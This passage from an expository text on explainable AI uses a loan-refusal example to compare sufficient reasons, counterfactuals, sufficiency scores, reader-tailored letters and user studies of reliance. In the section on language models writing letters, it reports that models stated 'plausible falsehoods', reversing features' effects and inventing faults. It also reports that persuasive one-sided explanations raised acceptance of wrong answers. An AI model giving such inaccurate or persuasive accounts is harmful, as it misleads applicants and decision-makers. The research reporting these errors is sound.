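Many models produce a score as well as a decision, and a sufficient reason guarantees only the decision. The lender's model approves when 2I + D + G is at least 3, so we can treat the distance from 3 as its confidence. Our applicant's total is 0, the lowest possible, so her refusal has the highest confidence a refusal can have. But {I=0} also covers someone with a clean record and a guarantor, whose total of 2 is one point short of approval.

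In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) measure this gap. For each explanation, they find the covered input whose score is closest to the boundary between the classes and call that score the minimum confidence threshold. They then run the deletion procedure with a stricter test, which deletes a value only if the worst score among the inputs covered afterward is still good enough.

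Suppose the lender wants reasons that cover only people who are at least two points short, meaning those with totals of 1 or less. {I=0} no longer passes. {D=0, G=0} doesn't either, since a high earner with that record scores 2. The explanations that pass are {I=0, D=0} and {I=0, G=0}.

On the census data, Chagas and colleagues explain an output in which the model had a confidence of 0.98. An ordinary sufficient reason with five features guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51, while a stricter explanation with six features guaranteed 0.89. The two shared only three features. For between 1% and 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, Chagas and colleagues found a reason of the same length with a better guarantee. This gives the lender one more basis for choosing among reasons, which is useful to a loan officer who is considering an override.

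Stronger guarantees require longer explanations. For one class in the spam data, raising the average guarantee from 0.52 to 0.89 increased the average length from about 13 features to 19. The guarantee also refers to the model's own confidence, so if the model is overconfident, its explanations will guarantee a confidence that is too high.

### Whether the decision was right

The guarantee holds for a given model and record, whether or not either is right. If the lender left out the applicant's freelance earnings, {I=0} still guarantees the refusal, but the refusal is a mistake. If a model refused everyone whose surname begins with M, that one fact would be a sufficient reason for each of those refusals, even though the rule is arbitrary.

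A logician would reply that a sufficient reason is only a claim about the model. That is fair, and such a claim can help someone find a bad decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. But this works only if the clinician knows which evidence is relevant, just as the applicant has to know what she earns. A letter that presents {I=0} as a justification for the refusal makes a further claim, which no solver has checked.

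### What would have made a difference

People who receive an unfavourable decision usually want to know what would change it. Besides contrastive explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues have developed a fuller answer, which follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In Stalnaker and Lewis's view, "if A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in all the situations where A holds that are closest to the actual one.

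Ignatiev and colleagues measure closeness by the number of features that differ. The approved inputs closest to our applicant's differ from hers in two features, and together they show that she needed a higher income and either a clean record or a guarantor. This answer is complete, and in her case it is the lender's whole rule. But to produce it, a program has to find every closest approved input, and with continuous features there may be infinitely many. Counting changes also treats erasing a default as no harder than finding a guarantor.

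The guarantee does not settle how people prefer to be told what would have changed a decision. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) compare two forms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. One gives a necessary reason, which is a part of the input such that changing all its values, to anything else, would have changed the decision. The other gives new values that would have changed the decision. They call these "sufficient reasons", which invites confusion because the values are sufficient to change the output, not to guarantee it.

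Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a program that suggests an outing and picks the beach on every hot day and no other day. "Because it is hot" is a necessary reason for the beach. The alternative takes two statements, one about mild weather and one about freezing weather. Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons are more compact, usually fewer, and better at showing what sets a case apart, and so seem to suit people better. They take the premise that people like short explanations from earlier work in cognitive science, and they ran no experiment in which people compared the two forms.

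Their argument applies only where necessary reasons exist. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an explanation, build it only from facts of the case, and ensure that every change to those facts changes the decision. For example, on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program picks the cinema, and there is no necessary reason for that choice.

Necessary reasons are awkward to use in credit decisions because so many of the features are amounts. With yes/no features, our applicant has the necessary reasons {I=0, D=0} and {I=0, G=0}, which match her contrastive explanations. But suppose the lender records income in dollars, with a threshold of $3,000 a month, and refuses someone who has a guarantor and earns $2,000. The model would still refuse her at $2,100, so her income is not a necessary reason, even though it is the only obstacle to approval. She needs to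 be told a new value for her income, $3,000.

### Another measure called sufficiency

Researchers who work on language use "sufficiency" for a score. An explanation of a text classifier often consists of highlighted words, and the score measures how well the output survives when the model sees only those words. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads text x, and let R be the highlighted words:

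- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where higher is better

The sufficiency score tests one altered text, whereas a sufficient reason must guarantee the same prediction for every altered text that keeps it. In the review "I enjoyed it", the word "enjoyed" might score almost perfectly, but it does not guarantee the prediction, since "I never enjoyed it" contains the same word.

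Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. This could happen with the review "Not boring, not silly", if the model reads roughly as a person would. One explanation highlights "not boring". Its sufficiency is good because those words alone still make a favourable review, but its comprehensiveness is poor because the remaining words, "not silly", do too. Another explanation highlights the two "not"s. Its sufficiency is poor because those words alone don't show whether the review is favourable, but its comprehensiveness is excellent because without them the review reads "boring, silly".

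Neither score is wrong, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures must be justified by the setting. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Someone has to decide whether listing a fact in that notice means that it was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it.

Another problem, noted in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), is that a model may never have seen such stripped texts in training and is unlikely to meet them in use. If its answer changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may handle fragments badly. The deletion test also treats all the highlighted words alike, which is why *Noiser* (2025) uses a "soft" version. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the soft test erases a random part of each list. According to *When Explainability Meets Privacy*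 (2025), a word's importance score sets the probability that each of its numbers survives, so a word with a score of 0.9 keeps about nine-tenths of them. This is gentler than deletion, but a partly erased word is hardly natural input either.

The length of the highlight also matters, because keeping more words makes it easier to preserve the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore gives every method the same number of words and adds a baseline that picks words at random. The paper also counts changed answers instead of measuring the drop in probability.

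"Sufficiency" has yet another meaning when applied to the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures it by how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the reasoning. Low uncertainty shows that the reasoning points to the answer, but not that the first model relied on that reasoning, for which the paper has other measures. Readers need to know which of these tests an explanation passed to understand what calling it "sufficient" means.

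### What each criterion can miss

Stability is another formal criterion. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a test that replaces words in a text without changing the decision and compares the importance scores before and after. Sufficient reasons can fail a similar test. If two members of staff run the deletion procedure in different orders, one applicant may receive {I=0} and another with an identical file may receive {D=0, G=0}. Both letters are true, but the applicants could reasonably wonder why they differ.

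Formal criteria are attractive partly because a program can check them without human raters, but an automatic score may not reflect what people value. Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the output of ten question-answering systems, which explained their answers by citing sentences from Wikipedia. The ratings correlated poorly with the usual automatic scores, which mostly measure overlap with sentences that human annotators had chosen. Those scores don't test sufficiency or necessity, so the result isn't evidence against either criterion, but it is a reason to measure human-centred criteria directly.

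| Criterion | What it measures | Does measuring it need people? | What can pass and still be a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited facts guarantee the output | No, though someone must decide which inputs are possible | A copy of the applicant's entire file |
| Minimality | Whether every cited fact is needed for the guarantee | No | "Your income is too low", when the recorded income is wrong |
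| Necessity | Whether the output would change if the cited facts were different | No | A default that the applicant cannot erase |
| Stability | Whether similar cases with the same output get similar explanations | No, though someone must define "similar" | "You did not meet our criteria", sent to everyone |
| Relevance to the question | Whether the explanation answers what the person asked | Yes, to find out the question | An invented reason, such as "employment stability" |
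| Comprehensibility | Whether the person understands the explanation | Yes | A clear letter about income that leaves out the need for a guarantor |
| Usefulness for action | Whether the person does better with the explanation than without it | Yes, unless their options and payoffs are already known | A false claim that every borrower needs a guarantor, which happens to help this applicant |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Yes, and someone must know the right answers | A warning that sends officers back to doubtful files but gives no reason for any refusal |

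## Fitting the explanation to its reader without making it false

Once a lender has computed what is true about a refusal, someone has to turn a small part of it into a letter. Tailoring may select among the true statements and rephrase them, but it must not add to them. The work can go in this order:

1. List the true statements about the decision, such as its sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations.
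2. Keep the ones this reader can use.
3. Leave out what the reader already knows.
4. Choose the level of detail and the wording.
5. Check every finished sentence against the model.
6. Give the reader a way to ask further questions.

### What the reader can use

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort readers by what they know and want. Developers know the technology and want to improve the model. Operators, such as bankers, know the field and want help with a decision. Validators, such as auditors, know something of both and check fairness and compliance. Subjects, such as customers, know little of either and want to understand or contest what happened to them. Dhar and colleagues assign SHAP and similar tools to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to every group except developers.

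The refused applicant has two contrastive explanations, but only {I, G} belongs in her letter, because she cannot erase the default. The loan officer can use both, because when looking for mistakes, the officer can correct a wrong default entry as easily as a wrong income.

Selecting features by their use to the reader also changes the emphasis. *Who Are You Explaining To?* describes XstrAI, a system that writes separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists from one fixed record of SHAP scores. In the patient texts, features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, moved up the order by about 0.6 places on average, and features such as age moved down by 0.3. Putting body mass index first is harmless unless the text implies that the order shows importance.

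### What the reader already knows

Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof. It rains at night and the floor gets wet. Bob knows about the hole but slept in a windowless room, so Mary tells him that it rained. Tom noticed the rain but has been away, so she tells him about the hole. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, use this story to define explanation in terms of the listener's beliefs. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people.)

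In their definition, a statement α explains a fact β to a person i if:

[α]ᵢ (Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

Here [α]ᵢ means "after i has revised their beliefs to include α", Bᵢ means "i believes that", and ⊥ is a contradiction. So after hearing α, i believes β and still has consistent beliefs.

This is logic-based abduction with the reader's beliefs in place of the theory T. In the technical sense, T was the lender's rule, which is the same for everyone. If T is whatever a particular reader believes, the minimal solutions differ from reader to reader, as they do for the refused loan:

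| What the reader already knows | Smallest additions that explain the refusal |
|---|---|
| The rule, but nothing in the file | {I=0}, or {D=0, G=0} |
| The rule, and that there is a default | {I=0}, or {G=0} |
| The rule, and that there is no guarantor | {I=0}, or {D=0} |
| The file, but not the rule | "The model refuses everyone whose recorded income is below the threshold" |

{G=0} alone fails the solver's check, because the model approves people without a guarantor if they have a high income and a clean record. It passes once we add the default that the reader knows about. A lender that shortens a letter this way should therefore run the check on the stated facts together with the facts it relies on the reader to supply, and make sure those facts are in the file.

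The definition also covers explanations that contradict what the reader believes. Our applicant thinks her income is above the threshold. If T contains that belief, standard abduction can't use I=0 as an explanation, because the two are inconsistent. Shvo and colleagues allow her to revise the belief. How she revises it depends on the wording. To accept "Your income is too low", she would have to give up something she knows to be true, while "the income we have on file is too low" lets her conclude that the file is wrong.

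Taken literally, the definition counts any consistent statement, however irrelevant, as an explanation for someone who already knows the outcome. The applicant already believes that the model refused her, and she will still believe it after hearing the statement. In one of Shvo and colleagues' examples, Mary gives Bob no explanation because she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet. To apply the account to a refusal letter, we have to set aside the applicant's knowledge of the refusal and ask what she would have needed to know to expect it.

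The definition also does not require the explanation to be true. If Mary told Bob that Tom had poured water all over the floor, Bob would conclude that the floor was wet, whether or not Tom had done so. Shvo and colleagues therefore add a separate condition, truthfulness, which requires the explainer to believe α. This rules out lies but not honest mistakes. A lender can meet a stricter standard because it can test α against the model.

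The explainer can only guess what the reader believes, and may guess wrong. If Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole, she tells him more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and the wet floor still makes no sense to him. The second mistake is worse, and a lender could easily make it. An applicant who defaulted nine years ago may assume that the record has expired. If the lender's letter leaves out the default because "she knows about it", she will not see why she needs a guarantor. Mary can also say "it rained and there is a hole in the roof", which works for both housemates and adds only one clause. This fuller explanation is usually the better choice for a lender that cannot ask its readers what they know.

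### Detail, wording and further questions

To describe the level of detail, Sokol and Flach call an understanding complete if it carries over to other cases, and sound if it is accurate about the case at hand, without oversimplification. A useful letter falls somewhere between two extremes. "We lend to people who can afford to repay" applies to every customer but tells them nothing about their own applications. "We refused an application with these four values" is accurate but doesn't tell the applicant what would happen with different values.

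They also distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use something, from structural understanding of how it works. Someone can operate a light switch without knowing about circuits. The applicant needs functional understanding, which for her means knowing which changes lead to approval. The auditor needs structural understanding and should get the rule itself.

When a reader doesn't know a term, the writer can simplify the explanation or explain the term before using it. *Position*, a paper on explaining neural networks, proposes a similar approach called "pre-explanation learning", in which people learn new concepts from the network before receiving the explanation. For the applicant, a letter with a sentence on what a guarantor does would be better than one that avoids the subject.

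Even when the detail is well chosen, a reader may want something else. Sokol and Flach describe explanation between people as a two-way process in which recipients want to customise, personalise and contest what they get. Answering a follow-up question often requires a new computation rather than a rewording of the first explanation.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, offer a language for such questions. They argue that no single notion of explanation suits all users, models and applications, so they let people specify the explanation they want, much as a database user writes a query. The language, ExplAIner, works on models with yes/no features. Its basic objects are partly completed inputs, such as (0, ?, ?, ?) for someone about whom we know only that I=0. It has four building blocks:

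- **AllPos(x)** holds if the model approves every way of completing x.
- **AllNeg(x)** holds if the model refuses every way of completing x.
- **x ⊆ y** holds if y contains every value in x, and possibly more.
- **x ≼ y** holds if y has at least as many values filled in as x.

A set of facts x is then sufficient for refusing applicant v if x ⊆ v and AllNeg(x). We ask for a sufficient reason by adding that no smaller part of x is sufficient, and for a shortest one by using ≼ to compare lengths. An earlier language, FOIL, lacked ≼, and Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL could not express the shortest sufficient reason even for decision trees.

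The three readers of the loan decision could put different queries to the same model:

| Reader | Formal query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which smallest sets of changes can bring approval? | {I, D} and {I, G} |
| Officer | How many entries must change, at minimum, to alter the decision? | Two |
| Auditor | Which features appear in any sufficient reason? | I, D and G, but not P |

For decision trees and certain circuits, a program can check AllPos and AllNeg quickly, and any fixed query then takes a fixed number of calls to a solver. A related language, Opt-FOIL, finds the best explanation under an order the user defines, such as fewest features or fewest changes. These results don't help with large neural networks, where such checks aren't quick.

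Few applicants will write their questions in logic, so someone has to translate them. "Would a higher income help?" could mean "Would a higher income alone change the decision?", and then the answer is no. It could also mean "Is a higher income part of a smallest set of changes that would change the decision?", and then the answer is yes. A chat program that picks one reading without saying so can correctly answer a different question from the one the applicant meant.

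### Three texts about one refusal

Here are texts for the three readers, with each sentence checked against the rule I ∧ (D ∨ G).

| Reader | Sentence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The income we have on file for you is below our threshold, and that was enough for a refusal. | True. The model refuses all eight inputs with I=0. |
| Applicant | A higher income would not have been enough by itself, because our records also show a default and no guarantor. | True. The model refuses I=1, D=0, G=0. |
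| Applicant | Under our current rule, the model will approve you if your recorded income rises above the threshold and you have a guarantor, even if the default stays on record. | True. The model approves I=1, G=1 whatever D and P are. |
| Officer | The refusal would stand if any one entry were wrong. | True. Changing I, D, G or P alone leaves a refusal. |
| Officer | It would become an approval if the income entry and either the default or the guarantor entry were wrong. | True. The model approves I=1, D=1 and I=1, G=1. |
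| Officer | Mistakes in the default and guarantor entries alone would make no difference. | True. The model refuses I=0, D=1, G=1. |
| Auditor | Postcode did not affect this refusal. | True. With P=0 and the other values unchanged, the model still refuses. |
| Auditor | Postcode cannot affect any decision this model makes. | True. The output is the same in all eight pairs that differ only in P. |
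| Auditor | Refusal rates may still differ between areas. | The rule cannot settle this, because it depends on who applies. |

The applicant's letter also needs a line stating the income on file and how to correct it. The lender has to check that line against its records, not the model.

A shorter letter might read, "A higher income would have got you the loan." This is false, even though it is friendly, easy to read and about the feature with the largest score. With I=1 and nothing else changed, the model's output for her is still a refusal.

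The mistake is tempting because low income was indeed enough for a refusal, but it doesn't follow that high income is enough for an approval. The same sentence would be true for an applicant with a low income and a clean record, even though {I=0} is a sufficient reason for refusing both applicants. A template that turned every {I=0} into this sentence would be right for some customers and wrong for others, and a lender that checked only a few letters might never notice.

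### When a language model writes the letter

A lender can word the explanation with fixed templates or a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses both methods on the same computed features. The templates are sentences with gaps, and the language model is told to put the features into one fluent sentence and add nothing. Researchers have measured whether language models actually keep to the computed explanation.

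Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the SHAP scores behind 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets, one of which consists of German loan applications. Each language model wrote to the person concerned about the three features with the largest scores. Another language model extracted the claims from the text, and the researchers compared them with the scores. The five models stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset. They did less well on whether a feature had counted for or against the person:

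| Language model | Direction correct, loans | Direction correct, all four datasets | Order of importance correct, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the cases where the text got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, it presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad news. For example, having no checking account had helped the German loan applicants, but it sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described its effect correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". An applicant who believed one might try to change something that had been helping her.

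Sometimes the language model's explanation found fault with the student even though none of the three features supported the decision. Two of the models produced explanations telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on employees whom a model had marked as likely to leave, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

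Stronger models than these are now available, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect accuracy to keep improving. But a lender that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may still get results like those at the bottom of the table. Accuracy here means agreement with the SHAP scores, so even a perfectly accurate explanation would repeat anything misleading in them.

These are rates per feature, and a letter discusses several features, so the share of letters with a mistake is higher. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started from 100 texts that covered four features each. The texts had 99% of the values, 96% of the directions and 90% of the ranks right, yet 31 of them contained at least one error. (He and Martens had deliberately picked the worst of four batches.)

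They then added a checking step. A language model lists what the text claims about each feature, a simple program compares the list with the SHAP table, and the model writing the text gets a note of any mismatch and tries again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, this cut the number of faulty texts to three. When He and Martens added another language model to improve the text's flow, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

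A lender could copy this loop, but the loop would not catch the error in "A higher income would have got you the loan." That sentence names the right feature and implies the right value and direction, but it is wrong about what the model would do with a changed input. A table of scores doesn't show this, so the lender has to test the claim on the model.

Gentle texts for lay readers may need the most checking. In an evaluation of XstrAI, a separate language model read the finished texts and inferred whether each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. It was right for every feature in the texts for clinicians and data scientists, but for only 70% in the texts for patients. Texts from plain one-step prompts that named patients as the audience scored 99%. Vagueness may account for some of the shortfall, because XstrAI leaves the numbers out of its patient texts. But its internal reviewer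 also caught a draft that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a predicted stroke when both had lowered the prediction.

### Who picks the version

A letter can be true in every sentence and still give only the reason that suits the lender. Suppose the lender used the earlier variant of its rule, I ∧ (D ∨ G ∨ P), which lets an address in area A make up for a default. The model refuses someone from another area who has a low income, a default and no guarantor. There are two sufficient reasons for the refusal, {I=0} and {D=0, G=0, P=0}. A lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can give {I=0} whenever both reasons apply.

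One formal test for bias would also miss this if the auditor applied it only to that refusal. Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026), in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, count a decision as biased if every sufficient reason for it includes the protected feature. They trained a small neural network to predict which technology workers seek mental health treatment, and found that 393 of its 1,257 predictions were biased by gender in this sense. The refusal above would count as unbiased because one sufficient reason for it, {I=0}, does not include postcode. The auditor would do better to check whether postcode appears in any sufficient reason, or to run the test on every possible input, including the high earners whose approval depends on their postcode.

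Shvo and colleagues note that the explanation an explainer prefers may not be the best one for the recipient. They also show that the same reasoning about beliefs lets someone choose a message that explains a fact to one person but not to another, as when parents talk over a child's head. A letter that gave only an internal code, such as "reason 14", would explain the refusal to the loan officer but not to the applicant. Dhar and colleagues warn that the design of explanations can obscure accountability and leave some people knowing less than others.

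Separate versions cause trouble even when everyone is honest. The applicant reads that her income was enough for the refusal. If she appeals and sees the officer's note, she reads that correcting her income would make no difference. Both are true, since the first is about what guaranteed the refusal and the second about what would undo it, but she could reasonably suspect that the lender has changed its story. (Texts that really contradict each other are a clearer warning, because at least one of them must be false.)

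*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes "hospitable" interpretability as an alternative to separate versions. This means keeping one record of a decision that gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions and leaves the differences between the answers visible instead of merging them into a single verdict. For the refused loan, the record would contain the applicant's, the officer's and the auditor's questions with their answers. It would also note, beside the two statements about income, that they answer different questions.

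A shared record makes selective explanation harder, because the auditor can see what the applicant was told and what she could have been told. It also depends less on guesses about the reader. An officer who suspects a mistake and an applicant who plans to reapply can each look up their own question. An applicant who has never thought about postcode can see that someone asked about it.

The drawback is that she has to find her answer among the others, and a person who wants to know how to get a loan may not read past the first page. The lender can avoid most of this problem by sending her the short letter, drawn from the record, and telling her how to see the rest. But the lender still decides which questions count as legitimate. If it omits the one about postcode, the record will be as selective as any letter, so auditors and applicants need to be able to add their own questions.

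## Testing whether people are better off with the explanation

To find out whether an explanation helps people, someone has to give it to them and record what they do. A lender can check every sentence of its letter against the model and still not know whether it helps the applicant. She may read that she needs a higher income and a guarantor, then work only on her income. The loan officer may read an accurate note and make the same decision they would have made without it.

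### Four measures

Most experiments measure one or more of the following.

- **Satisfaction** is how people rate an explanation, for instance for clarity, usefulness or trustworthiness.
- **Ability to predict the model** is how well people can say what it would do with a new or altered input.
- **Decision accuracy** is how often people's own decisions are right.
- **Appropriate reliance** is how often people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

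Suppose an officer reviews ten files and the model is right about six of them. If the officer copies the model every time, six decisions are right. Another officer follows the model on four of its six correct outputs and corrects two of its four mistakes, which also makes six. Both officers are 60% accurate, but only one of them ever catches a mistake. In general:

accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

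Here a is the share of the model's outputs that are right, g is the share of the right outputs that the person follows, and r is the share of the wrong outputs that the person corrects. An explanation that only makes people trust the model more will raise g and lower r, so accuracy can rise or fall.

The applicant can't overrule the model, so reliance in this sense doesn't apply to her. She has to decide what to do next, and her decision is right if it gets her the loan without wasted effort.

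Satisfaction can differ from the other measures because people often don't know what they have misunderstood. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people reviewed the decisions of a program that flags toxic comments and highlights the words that influenced each decision. They then rated their own understanding and took a test of it. The correlation between rating and score was 0.01, so the ratings were of practically no use in identifying who had understood.

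How well someone predicts the model can also differ from how accurately they make decisions. An officer who knows the lender's rule can predict every refusal but still can't tell that the income on file omits the applicant's freelance work. A colleague who knows about the freelance work may make the right decision without understanding the model.

Objective tests also have weaknesses. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three had given the same answers on the five images shown, so people could only compare their explanations. But the researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations. Someone who always trusts the most plausible explanation would do well on this test but would be misled by a poor model with plausible explanations.

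### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first, 27 master's students solved up to sixteen puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or a language model's written explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

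| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate and no more confident. The explanation made them more confident and no more accurate.

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 attempted ten hard puzzles each. One group worked without the AI and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a language model's explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. In a third experiment, 80 students in four groups answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and the AI was again right on six. The table leaves out three of the five puzzle groups. "Errors recovered" means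 that the student chose the correct answer when the AI's was wrong.

| Task, and what came with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
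| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, the students who read explanations recovered from fewer than half as many errors as those who saw probabilities. This is weak evidence against explanations. Each group had 20 students who faced four errors each, so the percentages amount to about 13 recoveries out of 80 with explanations and 30 out of 80 with probabilities. The statistical test compared all four AI groups at once and gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold. The answers also came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied those with explanations, and a network trained on such puzzles supplied those with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose the ten puzzles for each group separately, so the network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

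Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four AI groups either. Anyone who copied the AI on every puzzle would have scored 60%, so the people in these groups barely improved on the AI's own accuracy.

The result for the logic questions is much firmer. Students with the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than those in each of the other groups, and only they beat the 60% they could have had by copying. They were better both at following correct answers and at rejecting wrong ones. Even so, they missed more than half of the AI's errors. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, which is presumably a slip in one of the two places.)

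### Does it matter whether people can check?

The contrast may arise because people can check the AI's explanations of the logic questions. A reader who is told that an argument assumes something can reread the argument to check. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to use because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one possible cause, but say their experiments cannot isolate any single factor.

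Two details suggest that checkability doesn't fully account for the results. The expert's explanations were also in words and about the argument, yet the students who read them got only 55.5% right. The language models were also told to give a few lines of logic behind the best choice for the puzzles, but a short comment on every option for the logic questions. A student whose AI had chosen wrongly on a logic question could therefore read its comment on the right answer, which may have been enough to raise a doubt.

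An experiment on answers that people could not check gives this second idea some support. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were right. The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other figures.

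| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |

Arguments for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while arguments for and against it made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People who saw the model's full reasoning made exactly as many correct judgements as those who saw both sides, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right from wrong. The differences are also small for groups of this size. Even if we treat all of a group's roughly 200 judgements as independent, chance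 would produce a gap as large as the one between 53.8% and 60.4% nearly one time in five.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar danger in one-sided explanations. People who saw only a prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Persuasive explanations made people follow predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and decisions got no better on average.

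People seem to value being able to check an AI's answers. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, all 208 crowdworkers could open the documents that the AI had used. They overwhelmingly named those documents as their most useful source, whether or not they also had an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. But this finding again concerns what people consider useful, which may differ from what improves their decisions.

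A better test would use one set of logic questions and one AI, and would separately vary whether people can reread the passage while they study the explanation and whether the explanation covers every answer option or only the chosen one. If the benefit depends on checking the explanation against the passage, people without the passage should recover from fewer errors, whichever explanation they get.

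Until someone runs the test, a lender can reasonably do both. The officer's note can give the recorded income with the document it came from, so that the officer can compare the two. It can also state what would count against the refusal, for example that the model would approve the applicant if both her income and her default record were wrong.

### Formal explanations in front of people

It is hard to find experiments that give some people sufficient reasons and others SHAP scores or counterfactuals for the same decisions. The logicians argue against SHAP with proofs and computed examples, which show that the scores can mislead readers who treat them as measures of a feature's relevance. The proofs and examples don't show how many readers make that mistake, or whether those readers would understand a sufficient reason any better.

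*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports the nearest test of formal explanations. It used logical rules to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. A cactus, for example, might count as slow-growing if it is short, has the right number of arms and spines, bears flowers, has a thick stem and is not leaf-shaped. For each kind of specimen, participants studied two positive examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens without explanations, so the experiment measured how well an explanation had taught them the rule.

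Saribatur and colleagues gave four groups different explanations. The first group read the full logical explanation. The second read a version that clustered details leading to the same result, so that "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". The third read a version without the details that made no difference among the specimens in the experiment. The fourth read a version with both changes.

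Clustering improved understanding. People who read clustered explanations classified significantly more specimens correctly than those who read the full ones (p = .009), as did people who read explanations with both clustering and removal (p = .016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy.

Removal seems to have lowered effort, measured by the time people took to answer. The group with both removal and clustering was significantly faster than the group with full explanations and also faster than the group with clustering alone. Since the group with clustering alone lacked only removal, removal probably accounts for the gain in speed. But the group with removal alone was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations. It had just 15 members, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

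The evidence is also modest because the overall test for accuracy barely reached significance (p = .049) and the reported group sizes of 19, 19, 15 and 44 add up to 97, not the stated total of 99. Neither confidence nor the perceived usefulness of the explanations differed significantly between the groups, so Saribatur and colleagues would have missed the effect on accuracy if they had collected only ratings.

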